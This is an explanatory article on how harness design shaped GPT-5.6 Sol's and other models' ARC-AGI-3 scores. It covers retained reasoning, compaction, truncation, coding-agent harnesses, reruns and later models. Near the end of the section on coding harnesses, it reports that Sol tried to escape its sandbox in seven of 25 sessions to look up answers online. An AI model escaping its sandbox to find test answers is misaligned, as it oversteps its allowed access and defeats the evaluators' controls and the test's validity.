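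OpenAI also points to Sol's record in commercial video games, some of which take far longer than anything in ARC-AGI-3. Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the end of its training data. Pokémon is weak evidence because the web has many guides to it. Slay the Spire 2 is somewhat better evidence, although it is a sequel and Sol could have known the first game well. These results show that Sol can carry out a long plan under some conditions, but they don't isolate memory as the reason, because Sol played both games with different software from ARC Prize's.

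François Chollet has since accepted that testers may fairly use general-purpose API settings not designed for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Keeping a model's reasoning is one such setting. But poor memory can't explain all of Sol's failures. Even with OpenAI's harness, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the average person's estimated 48%.

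## How the test harness limited the model's memory

With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model's only record of earlier moves is the text it receives on each turn. The model can use a conclusion from ten moves earlier only if that text still includes it.

The text starts with the system prompt, a short set of standing instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* prints the April version, which ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The prompt doesn't mention the private reasoning that comes before the reply, and the harness discards that reasoning.

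### The first moves of cd82

In the game cd82, the player turns a container and applies paint to copy a pattern. Sol's opening might go as follows, with thoughts and notes invented to show what the harness keeps and deletes.

| Move | What the new frame shows | What Sol works out in private (deleted) | What Sol writes with its move (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A container, and a pattern at the top left | The pattern could be decoration or a target | Trying button 3 |
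| 2 | The container has turned | Button 3 turns the container, and the pattern may be something to copy | Button 3 turns it; trying button 5 |
| 3 | Paint has appeared on one side | The paint goes where the container points, so four more moves should copy the pattern | Button 5 paints; turning it again |

Before move 4, Sol receives the system prompt, all four frames so far and its three short notes. It can infer from these what the two buttons do, but they don't include its earlier guess that the pattern was a target or its plan for the next four moves. It has to work both out again from the picture.

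Sol could have avoided this by writing more. If its second note had said that the pattern might be the target, the harness would have carried that idea forward with the rest of the reply. The harness doesn't require a particular length or format. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, it accepts either ordinary text that names an action or a structured reply with exactly one action, and it prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid.

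OpenAI looked at the runs and found that Sol's notes were brief. The harness deleted Sol's plans, but Sol had also left them out of its notes, the only place where they would have survived. This makes sense because OpenAI trains its models to reason in private before they reply. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the models usually don't need to repeat their plans in the visible text.

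### When the record reaches 175,000 characters

The harness also limits how much of the visible record it keeps, using a method called rolling truncation. Once the conversation is longer than 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages to make room for new ones.

If the harness writes out every cell, each 4,096-cell frame takes up at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 frames fit within the limit. The real number is probably lower, because notes and any spaces between the numbers also take up room. Some moves produce several frames, so the limit can cover fewer moves than frames.

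Some levels take longer than the 40 or so frames the model could see. Level 6 of the public game vc33 needs about 50 actions, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so even an efficient player would lose the start of the level before finishing it. An inefficient player could take 250 actions before ARC Prize's limit of five times the baseline stopped the run, and it would take most of them without being able to see how the level began.

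In cd82, the first frame and the first note would disappear after about 40 moves, and the note that button 3 turns the container would disappear soon after. That loss may not matter, since Sol would have used the button many times by then and could see its effect in more recent frames. Losing something that happened only once, such as a button that did nothing or a move that lost the game, is more serious. Sol would have to use more actions to rediscover it, which lowers its score. It could copy its most important rules into every new note to keep them from being dropped, but it would have to know in advance which ones it would need.

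A player can usually finish the first level before the harness drops any messages. The harness starts dropping them in later levels, which are harder, build on earlier ones and count for more of the score.

Sol could have handled a much longer record. OpenAI says its models read these grids at about one token per character, so 175,000 characters take up roughly a sixth of Sol's 1,050,000-token context window. But the model rereads the record on every move, so a longer one would have cost more, and OpenAI says a fuller context can slightly impair performance.

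### The same moves with retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI changed both rules. With retained reasoning, the context keeps Sol's private reasoning along with the frames and notes. Before move 4 in cd82, the context would still contain Sol's idea that the pattern is a target and its plan for the next four moves. Sol would only need to check that the last move worked as expected and then make the next one.

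Restoring the model's earlier reasoning takes little extra work for a developer who uses OpenAI's Responses API, the newer of the company's two main interfaces for sending text to a model. Each response has an ID, and the API restores the reasoning if the developer includes that ID in the next request.

Retained reasoning also preserves mistakes. If Sol had decided on move 1 that the pattern was decoration, it would keep seeing that conclusion on later moves. This is a real risk, since Claude Opus 4.7 kept following a false rule in ka59 even without retained reasoning, but the benefits for Sol seem to have been much larger.

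With compaction, the system summarizes the conversation when the context reaches a limit, which OpenAI set at 175,000 tokens, and the game continues from the summary. In cd82, the summary might record that button 3 turns the container, button 5 paints and the player has to copy the pattern. Sol would lose most of the old frames but keep what it had learned from them. The context is then short again, whereas with rolling truncation it stays almost full for the rest of the game.

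A summary can leave out a detail that later matters. Retained reasoning also takes up space, so the first summary may come sooner than the limit suggests. If Sol used 2,000 tokens of reasoning per move, about 28 moves would fit before the first summary, compared with 42 without the reasoning.

### OpenAI's experiment

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI published their results on 29 July 2026, twenty days after Sol's release. They rebuilt ARC Prize's harness on the Responses API, turned on both settings and ran Sol at max effort on the 25 public games. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3% on the same games with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which their article calls the official harness.

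The new setup also used about one sixth as many output tokens. These include private reasoning, which fell because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. Bigio and Sanders also write that Sol learned better over time and followed more coherent strategies.

A video at the top of the article shows Sol playing one game in both harnesses. With OpenAI's harness, it solves all six levels, while no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for that game had got past the first.

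A lucky run in one or two games can't explain the result, however. Each public game is worth 4 percentage points, and Sol's total score rose by 25, so Sol must have improved in at least seven games.

The article doesn't show how much each setting contributed. Bigio and Sanders describe retaining the reasoning first and then replacing truncation with compaction, which they say raised the score further. But they give a score only for the two changes together, so either one could account for nearly all of the increase.

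A later experiment with another model suggests that compaction can preserve much of a model's performance even without its private reasoning. *When the harness decides success* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a selection of ARC-AGI-3 games with several versions of the harness. One version used compaction and told the model to take notes, but still deleted its private reasoning. Gemini scored 63 points with this version, compared with 72 with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which uses compaction and also keeps the reasoning. Sol might have responded differently, especially if it was worse at taking notes, but the result is a reason not to assume that deleting the private reasoning caused most of the reduction in Sol's score.

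OpenAI's article also gives only one score for each harness, with no margin of error, and doesn't specify whether 38.3% is a single run, an average or the best of several. The 13.3% seems to come from ARC Prize, since *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) attributes it to the foundation's own evaluation at max effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each verified score. So the comparison is probably between one run by ARC Prize and one or more runs by OpenAI, each with its own software. Chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points, but the ratio between the scores is less certain than the word "tripled" in the article's title suggests.

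### What Sol might have scored on the semi-private games

OpenAI tested only the public games, because ARC Prize doesn't give developers access to the semi-private set. ARC Prize's results table still lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6.

Any estimate of the missing score depends on the method. Sol's semi-private score would have reached about 22% if the two settings had multiplied it by the same factor as the public score, or about 33% if they had added the same number of percentage points. Neither method is obviously better. The settings might help less on harder games, because Sol would fail more of them for other reasons, or help more, because those games need longer plans.

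ARC Prize's conflicting descriptions of the two sets add to the uncertainty. ARC Prize calls the public games materially easier in its technical report, but in its current testing policy it describes the public set as harder and expects semi-private scores to be higher. Sol did better on the public games with the Standard harness, which fits the technical report, but that is only one model.

There is good evidence that these settings can help on the semi-private games. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on those games at max effort, and its score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Astra is a much stronger model than Sol, so we can't infer from its gain how large Sol's would have been.

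### Did Sol beat Claude Opus 5?

The reports on Sol and its closest rival in July contain four scores, which come from different games and different software:

| Model and score | Games | Harness | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, 7.78% | Semi-private (55) | Standard | ARC Prize |
| Sol, 13.3% | Public (25) | Standard | ARC Prize |
| Sol, 38.3% | Public (25) | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI |
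| Claude Opus 5, 30.16% | Semi-private (55) | ARC Prize's official setup | ARC Prize |

Sol scored 7.78% and 13.3% with the same harness on different games, so the gap between those scores comes from the games and some luck. The increase from 13.3% to 38.3% was on the same games and comes mainly from the change in harness. Comparing 7.78% directly with 38.3% combines both differences and makes the new settings appear to have raised Sol's score almost fivefold.

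The Decoder's headline about OpenAI's results says OpenAI claims that Sol beats Opus 5, and its article compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The text of OpenAI's article doesn't mention Opus 5, but The Decoder also cites posts on X as a source.

Opus 5's score of 30.16% comes from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists it under verified scores, for which the foundation uses those games, and gives the model's results on the public games separately. Sol scored 38.3% on a different set of games with different software, so the two scores can't show which model was better.

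The reasoning effort also differed. Sol ran at max, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high because it had little time before the release. A higher setting might have raised Opus 5's score, though more effort doesn't always help.

A fair comparison would need both models to play the same games, each with the memory features its developer provides. The rough estimates of 22% and 33% for Sol fall on either side of Opus 5's score, which doesn't include any gain it might get from a better harness. OpenAI's experiment does show that Sol's 22-point deficit in the verified scores was not a reliable measure of the difference between the two models.

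### OpenAI's case for testing models as people use them

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developer trained it and the way customers use it. ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, so a harness that removes these features tests Sol under conditions that OpenAI didn't train it for and that users of those products don't encounter. OpenAI says this had happened before, when a public benchmark it doesn't name gave surprisingly low scores and the company found that the testers' generic harness had dropped the reasoning.

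As further evidence, OpenAI points to commercial games that Sol had played with other software:

| Game | How Sol played | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon FireRed | From images of the screen only | Finished the game |
| Slay the Spire | By operating the computer through Codex | Won, in a stream by the research group Epoch AI |
| Slay the Spire 2 | Through Codex | Won a randomized daily challenge, shown by Ethan Mollick |
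| Baba Is You | Not stated by OpenAI | Completed the first stages |

Of the four results, the one on Baba Is You is the most relevant and also the weakest. Baba Is You is a grid puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around, so it calls for some of the same reasoning as ARC-AGI-3. Sol completed the first stages, but that doesn't show it could handle the harder ones. Together the results make it less likely that Sol was simply bad at games, but the experiment on the public set is much better evidence about memory because OpenAI could compare two harnesses on the same games.

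The human baseline is another argument for OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's policy is to try to use the same procedure for people and AI. A person who guesses on the second move that a pattern is the target still remembers the guess on the third. To play under Sol's conditions, the volunteers in San Francisco would have had to forget their thoughts after every move and start again from a log of pictures and short notes. Sol could reread 40 old frames exactly, which no person could do, but for holding on to a plan, retained reasoning is closer to what the human testers had.

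OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. It published its own 7.78% score at launch, when that was a record, and criticized the harness five days after Opus 5 broke the record. This is a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make OpenAI's explanation wrong. Anyone with API access can try the same settings on the public games.

### ARC Prize's case for one harness

ARC Prize wanted to test every company's models with the same minimal harness. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect better software around the model or more time spent finding the right settings, and readers would have trouble telling which. The foundation also argues that the Standard harness supplies all the information a player needs, so the model only has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that could learn any skill a person can,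 should be able to do this.

ARC Prize's strongest evidence concerns harnesses that people design specifically for the games. Before launch, it hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. Performance was excellent in some games and no better than before in others. ARC Prize concluded that scores from harnesses designed for the games partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

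That objection is convincing against a harness that contains a strategy for the games, but much weaker against OpenAI's settings, which include nothing specific to grids or buttons and which the company already used for unrelated work. The technical report says the official leaderboard is for models behind a general-purpose API, and it predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will eventually become part of such APIs. Its example is reasoning before answering, which researchers first added from outside and OpenAI later built into o1. By that standard, retained reasoning looks more like part of the product than help from the tester.

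The argument about note-taking is stronger. An agent that works for days will eventually run out of context and have to choose what to keep. The Standard harness tests that skill, but very strictly, because it deletes the model's reasoning after every move, long before the context is full. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor note-taking.

### The older API and Chollet's reply

There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had treated the companies alike. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether the foundation had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. In its article, OpenAI tells developers to use the Responses API instead of what it calls the legacy Chat Completions API, but doesn't say which one ARC Prize used for Sol.

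If Opus 5 kept some of its reasoning between moves and Sol kept none, the gap between their verified scores of 30.16% and 7.78% partly reflects the interfaces. If the harness deleted both models' reasoning, they played under the same rule, though it may still have hurt one of them more. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized approach without provider-specific settings, which suggests equal treatment. *When the harness decides success* also describes the Standard harness as sending back only visible text, but it examined a version from September, two months after the tests. The available evidence leans towards ARC Prize's account but is not conclusive.

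François Chollet's reply to OpenAI was more accommodating than the foundation's defence of a single approach. He said testers may not use a harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format, but they may use general-purpose API settings that are available to all API users and that the developer didn't create for ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's two settings meet both requirements. The rule is less clear about how testers choose among permitted settings. OpenAI picked these after studying Sol's failures on the public games, and the technical report warns that even choosing a configuration by hand can artificially raise a score. The concern is small here because OpenAI chose the settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. It would be more serious if a company tried dozens of combinations and reported the best result.

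Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". He said ARC Prize and OpenAI had discussed at length how to test OpenAI's models, particularly with compaction, and he welcomed OpenAI "starting to figure out the answer". So the best way to run Sol apparently wasn't obvious to OpenAI either when ARC Prize tested it.

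The Decoder took the reply as an admission that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The reply supports that reading if the score is meant to show what Sol can do with the features its users have. It doesn't imply that ARC Prize broke its own rules or miscalculated the score, and Chollet didn't claim either.

OpenAI's result meets only half of Chollet's condition on reporting. The article explains the settings clearly, but for cost it gives only the reduction in output tokens. That isn't enough to work out a price, because users also pay for the text the model reads, and in these games it reads a long record on every move. ARC Prize has since adopted much of Chollet's position by reporting scores from both of its harnesses, with the cost beside each. Google's models also show a difference between the harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored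 49.8% with the Standard harness and 97.5% with the Provider Adapter.

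## Harnesses that let the model write code

OpenAI's harness let Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but Sol still had to reason entirely in words. Other developers connected models to coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can write programs, run them and save files between moves. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with a harness of this kind.

### How Schema works

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a harness called Schema in July and present it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model work like a physicist, proposing a law, testing it and changing it when a prediction fails.

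The model first turns the grid into objects and variables, so that 4,096 numbers become something like "red square, row 20, column 5". It then writes the game's rules as a program that takes the current grid and an action and returns the predicted next grid. Another tool, called backtest, runs this program over the moves already made and compares its output with what the game showed.

Suppose, in an invented game, the model presses "right" and the red square moves from column 5 to column 6. The model writes the rule that "right" adds 1 to the square's column, and keeps pressing:

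| Press of "right" | Program's prediction | What the game shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Column 7 | Column 7 |
| 3rd | Column 8 | Still column 7, next to a grey cell |

The third prediction fails, so the rule is wrong or incomplete. The model changes it to "right adds 1 to the column unless the next cell is grey" and reruns all three moves. The new rule gives columns 6, 7 and 7, which matches the record.

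The record would also fit a different rule, that the square can move right only twice. So passing the backtest doesn't prove that a rule is correct, and the model may need more real moves to tell the two rules apart. If it moves the square left and then presses "right" again, the square will move under the first rule and stay put under the second.

Once the program predicts well, the model can use it to plan. Schema uses breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on until one reaches the goal, so the first solution it finds is the shortest. The search can simulate thousands of moves without affecting RHAE, which counts only moves in the real game. The model still has to guess the goal, and if it guesses wrong, the plan will reach the guessed goal without ending the level.

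### Schema's scores and the rerun rule

Schema scored 95.35% with Sol and 98.98% with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Zeng and colleagues measured both scores themselves on the public set, and ARC Prize has not verified them. The scores do not directly measure performance on the harder semi-private games.

Both scores include reruns. Sol first played every game at xhigh effort. If it scored below 80% on a game, it played that game again at max, and the higher score counted. In the Claude version, Opus 4.8 played first and Fable 5 did the reruns, so the 98.98% combines results from both models.

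A rule like this can raise the total even if the second attempt is no better on average. Suppose an agent scores 100% in half its runs of a game and 60% in the other half, for an average of 80%. If it gets a second try after every 60% and keeps the better result, its average rises to 90%, even though it plays no better. ARC Prize's verified scores come from a single run.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Schema's released Claude logs contain only the runs that counted, so it is hard to tell how much reruns raised its score. As a rough guide, Fable 5 scored 94.6% in one run with the paper's own harness and at least 97.4% when the better of two was kept, so reruns may account for only a few points of a score near 99%.

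The number of actions allowed matters more. Some of the Claude runs took up to 3,000 actions per game. When Fox and colleagues counted only the first 500, Schema's score fell to 84.4%.

### PRO-LONG

Fox and her colleagues at Duke University built PRO-LONG around a simpler idea. After every action, the harness adds the new frame, the action and the model's summary of its plan to a log file, and it never shortens or deletes anything in that file. The model can search the log with code, for example to find every move that changed the score, so it needs to read only the results.

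PRO-LONG grew out of the Duke harness that ARC Prize tried before launch. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Duke harness solved the three games then public in about as many actions as people needed. PRO-LONG's current prompt is about 30 lines long, while WorldModeler, a competing harness, uses about 600 lines to tell the model how to build and update a simulator.

The log made a large difference. With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% on the public games as an ordinary coding agent and 41.2% with PRO-LONG. Fox and colleagues also took away some of the tools while leaving the log in place:

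| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search them for text patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

A complete record was of limited use until the model could analyse it with code. Letting the model run Python raised its score by 11 points, while letting it write files, which is how coding agents normally keep notes, raised it by only 3.

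How much the log helped also depended on the game. In cd82, the game with the container and the paint, the screen shows most of what the player needs, and GPT-5.5 regularly finished it with or without the log. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log but averaged 34.2% without it.

GPT-5.5 simulated the game m0r0 without being told to. It wrote functions for how the blocks move, extended them when later levels added switches, and searched the possible positions of both blocks for routes of more than 50 actions. In another game, Fable 5 replayed the whole log through its own simulator, found where the predicted and recorded boards differed, and corrected a rule. This is essentially Schema's method, but the models came up with it themselves.

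ARC Prize saw the same behavior when it ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a route-finding program, `maze_solver.py`. It then added `combat_solver.py` for fights, `patrol_solver.py` for moving guards, and a fourth program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

### Model, tools or designers?

Sol's four scores on the public set show how much there is to explain:

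| Harness | Sol's score | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | 13.3% | Max |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | Max |
| Jeremy Berman's, with code | 73.7% | Xhigh |
| Schema, with code | 95.35% | Xhigh, then max for reruns |

Coding agents also have better memory than the Standard harness, so writing code can't account for the whole increase from 13.3%. OpenAI raised Sol's score to 38.3% with better memory alone, so 38.3% is the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of code.

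NVIDIA (2026) gives most of the credit to the system around the model. Its agent system AVO scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, and NVIDIA compares this with the 30% Opus 5 scored by itself. But the 30% comes from the semi-private games and the 100% almost certainly from the easier public ones, so the comparison exaggerates what AVO added.

PRO-LONG's tool experiment is better evidence of the tools' effect because the model, the games and the log stayed the same. It also makes sense that code would help Sol, which had trouble with long plans, because a search program can reliably keep track of 50 moves. ARC Prize credits such scores to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

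But the search program is useless until the game's rules have been worked out, which only the model can do. A coding agent has no built-in rule that a grey cell is a wall, for example. If the model gets the rules wrong, its simulator will be wrong too, and even an efficient search may return moves that fail in the real game.

The developer Jeremy Berman tested how little help a model needs. His harness consists of a coding agent, a command for making moves and a log file, with no code written for ARC-AGI-3 and no instruction to build a simulator. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games in a single attempt, according to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The model wrote 269 programs with nearly 12,700 lines of code, including a program to read the board for each of the 25 games, a search function for 23 and a playable simulator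 for nine.

The whole run cost $540, or about $22 per game, because the model could write a function once and run it thousands of times. Sol's official run cost roughly $360 per game, though with a different model and on harder games.

Sol scored 73.7% in the same harness, with Codex in place of Claude Code, and used about three times as many actions as Opus 5. Most of the 22-point gap between them probably comes from the models. PRO-LONG reports a similar gap under its 500-action limit, where Fable 5 scored 82.1% in the better of two runs and GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% in the best of five.

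Opus 5 came within four points of NVIDIA's 100% in Berman's bare setup, so a cleverer harness could add little. Sol seems to have gained more from Schema's detailed guidance. It scored almost 22 points higher with Schema than in Berman's harness, but the reruns and the higher effort setting account for some of that difference.

The designers' share is the hardest to measure, because a developer who has played the public games can put what they learned into a prompt or a tool, even unintentionally. This issue came up on the benchmark's first day, when the company Symbolica reported 36% with Claude Opus 4.6. In the forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the company's statement that its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

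If so, the specific prompts didn't help much. Symbolica's harness, in which one agent directs four others, scores 39.0% under the current scoring program. PRO-LONG scored 42.4% with the same model, a single agent and a far more general design.

Schema could have helped the model even if its designers knew nothing about any particular game. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a correct program can predict the next grid exactly. If outcomes were random, even a correct program would often fail this kind of backtest. Schema therefore suits the benchmark's format, and would probably not meet Chollet's condition that a harness contain no knowledge of that format.

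A model can also have information about the public games before it plays them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they tested came out after ARC-AGI-3, which may have given them an advantage. Bedi (2026) shows how large that advantage could be. An agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, then read the manuals and scored 96.42%, but the GPT-5.6 agent had already done much of the discovery.

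Berman's harness blocked internet access. Sol tried to escape its sandbox, the closed-off environment where it ran its code, in seven of its 25 sessions to look for answers online. Opus 5 didn't try this in any of its sessions.

### The offline competition and other unseen games

The clearest way to rule out prior knowledge of the games is to test a finished system on games that neither its designers nor its model could have seen. ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 did this with the fully private set. Entrants submitted their systems through Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. The systems had to run offline, so they couldn't call Sol or Opus 5 through an API and had to use models small enough for the competition's hardware.

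ARC Prize awarded the first milestone prizes, worth $37,500, for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. The research group Tufa Labs won with an entry called The Duck. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compressed to about 27 gigabytes.

The Duck harness lets the model play by writing Python in a live session, where the game state is available as variables. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on a region. The harness drops the oldest messages to save space, much as the Standard harness does, but anything the model has stored in a variable can remain after those messages are gone. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs found that its handmade tools made the model play worse, and that the improvements came from images and better base models.

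The second and third entries used a slightly larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which looked at pictures of the board and chose its moves directly. The Duck was the only one of the three winners that wrote code, which is encouraging for the method. But the entries also used different models, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of writing code.

Tufa Labs went on to win the competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal's report on the 4 December results. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Fox and colleagues won first place in the separate paper track with PRO-LONG.

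The winning score is more than nine times Sol's 7.78%, although the two scores come from different sets of hidden games, and the winning system had to run without any frontier model. Nobody could have written the answers to those games into the harness, but its designers still deserve a good deal of credit, since they had months to find out what helps a small model learn new games. It is less clear whether writing code was still the main reason for the score, because Faisal doesn't describe how Tufa's final entry worked.

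Gains from tuning a harness on familiar games may not carry over to new ones. The maker of the third-placed milestone entry found that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the competition's leaderboard. Researchers from Amazon and two German universities had language models improve their own harnesses, in a study of 2,025 evaluations described in EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*. The new harnesses did better on the games used to develop them. On games held back from development, the average gain was only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), so there may have been no real gain.

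That study tested whether the improvements carried over, not whether access to code helps in new games. Schema, PRO-LONG and Berman's harness might all do well on the semi-private set, but their published scores come from the public set. A strong enough model may not need these harnesses, since GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all the semi-private games without running any code.

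## Tests that separate the model from its harness

Sol's scores with coding agents come from the public games, and each harness changed several things at once. ARC Prize's tests are better suited to separating the model from the harness. Since July, the foundation has run newer models with the Standard harness it used for Sol, and several of them, including GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter too. The scores below come from the semi-private games unless noted otherwise.

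### Newer models with the Standard harness

If the Standard harness had kept every model in single figures, it could have explained Sol's score by itself. It didn't:

| Model | Score published | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 June 2026 | High | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Max | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | High | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | High | 54.8% |
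| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Max | 62.7% |

The best comparison is between Sol and Astra at max effort, since both models come from OpenAI. Eight weeks after Sol, Astra scored eight times as high. It also seems to have used fewer tokens. Astra's run cost $26,098, and Alberto Romero put Sol's at close to $20,000, but Astra cost about twice as much per token. At Sol's launch prices, Astra's run would have cost roughly $13,000 to $16,000.

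The comparison with Opus 5 is less certain, because the dispute over APIs leaves some doubt about whether Opus 5 kept any reasoning between moves. ARC Prize also put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, although its results table has no such score. If that figure is right and covers Claude Fable 5, Sol trailed an existing rival even while holding the verified record.

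### How Opus 5 played

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help. Opus 5 also translated games into algebraic notation and came up with its own equations for reflections, behavior the foundation had not seen before.

The game ar25 shows why an equation is useful. If a mirror is at column 31, an object at column *x* is reflected at column 62 − *x*, so an object at column 20 is reflected at column 42. If the mirror moves to column *m*, the reflection is at column 2*m* − *x*, and a player with this general equation only has to change *m*. (These equations are an illustration, not a quotation from Opus 5.) Level 2 of ar25 lets the player move the mirror, and that is where Claude Opus 4.7 started inventing rules about punching holes.

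Opus 4.8 had come close to this in June. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model noted by frame 5 of ar25 that blue moved left 3 while orange moved right 3, and that these movements were reflections about column 31. It won the level in 24 actions. But in another game, dc22, it won three levels and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, trying five contradictory theories and repeating identical clicks. The cause could be poor reasoning, or it could be that the model no longer had access to what it had already tried.

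Opus 5 completed five public games that ARC Prize says no model had beaten before, four of them at or above human level. According to The Decoder, this brought the number of solved public games to six, so models had previously beaten only one. Sol was the first verified frontier model to beat any game, so it almost certainly beat that one. Sol's only reported win was therefore probably in a public game, and its 7.78% score may not include any completed games.

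Part of Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 could come from Anthropic training it on similar puzzles. Unlike earlier models, it was in development after the benchmark and its format became public. Guanghan Ning looked for signs of this with Witness, his private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

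Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the weak result on one unusual game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 in some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less than on ARC-AGI-3. So Opus 5 probably did get better at unfamiliar games in general, but the jump from 1.5% to 30.16% overstates the improvement. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

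### Did the Standard harness change after July?

The comparison between Sol and Astra is valid only if ARC Prize ran both with the same harness. In July, OpenAI described a harness that kept a record of moves with brief notes, deleted private reasoning and dropped the oldest messages after 175,000 characters. In September, ARC Prize described one that lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Both harnesses have the same rule about notes, though the September post gives no length limit. In its announcement, reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), ARC Prize describes only the Provider Adapter as new.

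ARC Prize changed the system prompt on 1 June, before it tested Sol. The April prompt told the model that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn, but ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models often still replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". The new prompt explicitly invites the model to write down context for later turns.

Sol wrote only brief notes even though the new prompt invited longer ones, so its poor note-taking is harder to blame on the harness alone. The prompt change also makes Sol's eighteenfold lead over GPT-5.5 harder to interpret, because ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.5 with the old prompt. The foundation didn't retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. But the new prompt probably didn't raise scores much by itself, since GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna came out after the change and scored only 0.8% and 0.18%.

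ARC Prize may have set different spending limits for Sol's run and Astra's. When Opus 4.8 went over the $10,000 limit for a run, the foundation said it would introduce a hard maximum for each game but didn't give the amount. Sol's run cost about $360 per game and Astra's, at max effort, about $475. If ARC Prize cut off some of Sol's games at a lower limit, Sol lost a few chances that Astra had. That seems unlikely to explain a difference of 55 percentage points, and nothing else suggests a change large enough to explain it.

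### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

For the reverse comparison, ARC Prize kept the model fixed and changed the harness. It ran Astra on the semi-private games at all six effort levels, once with the Standard harness and once with the Provider Adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
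| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost in every row. At max effort it added 36 percentage points and reduced the cost by a third. At low effort it added more than 80 points.

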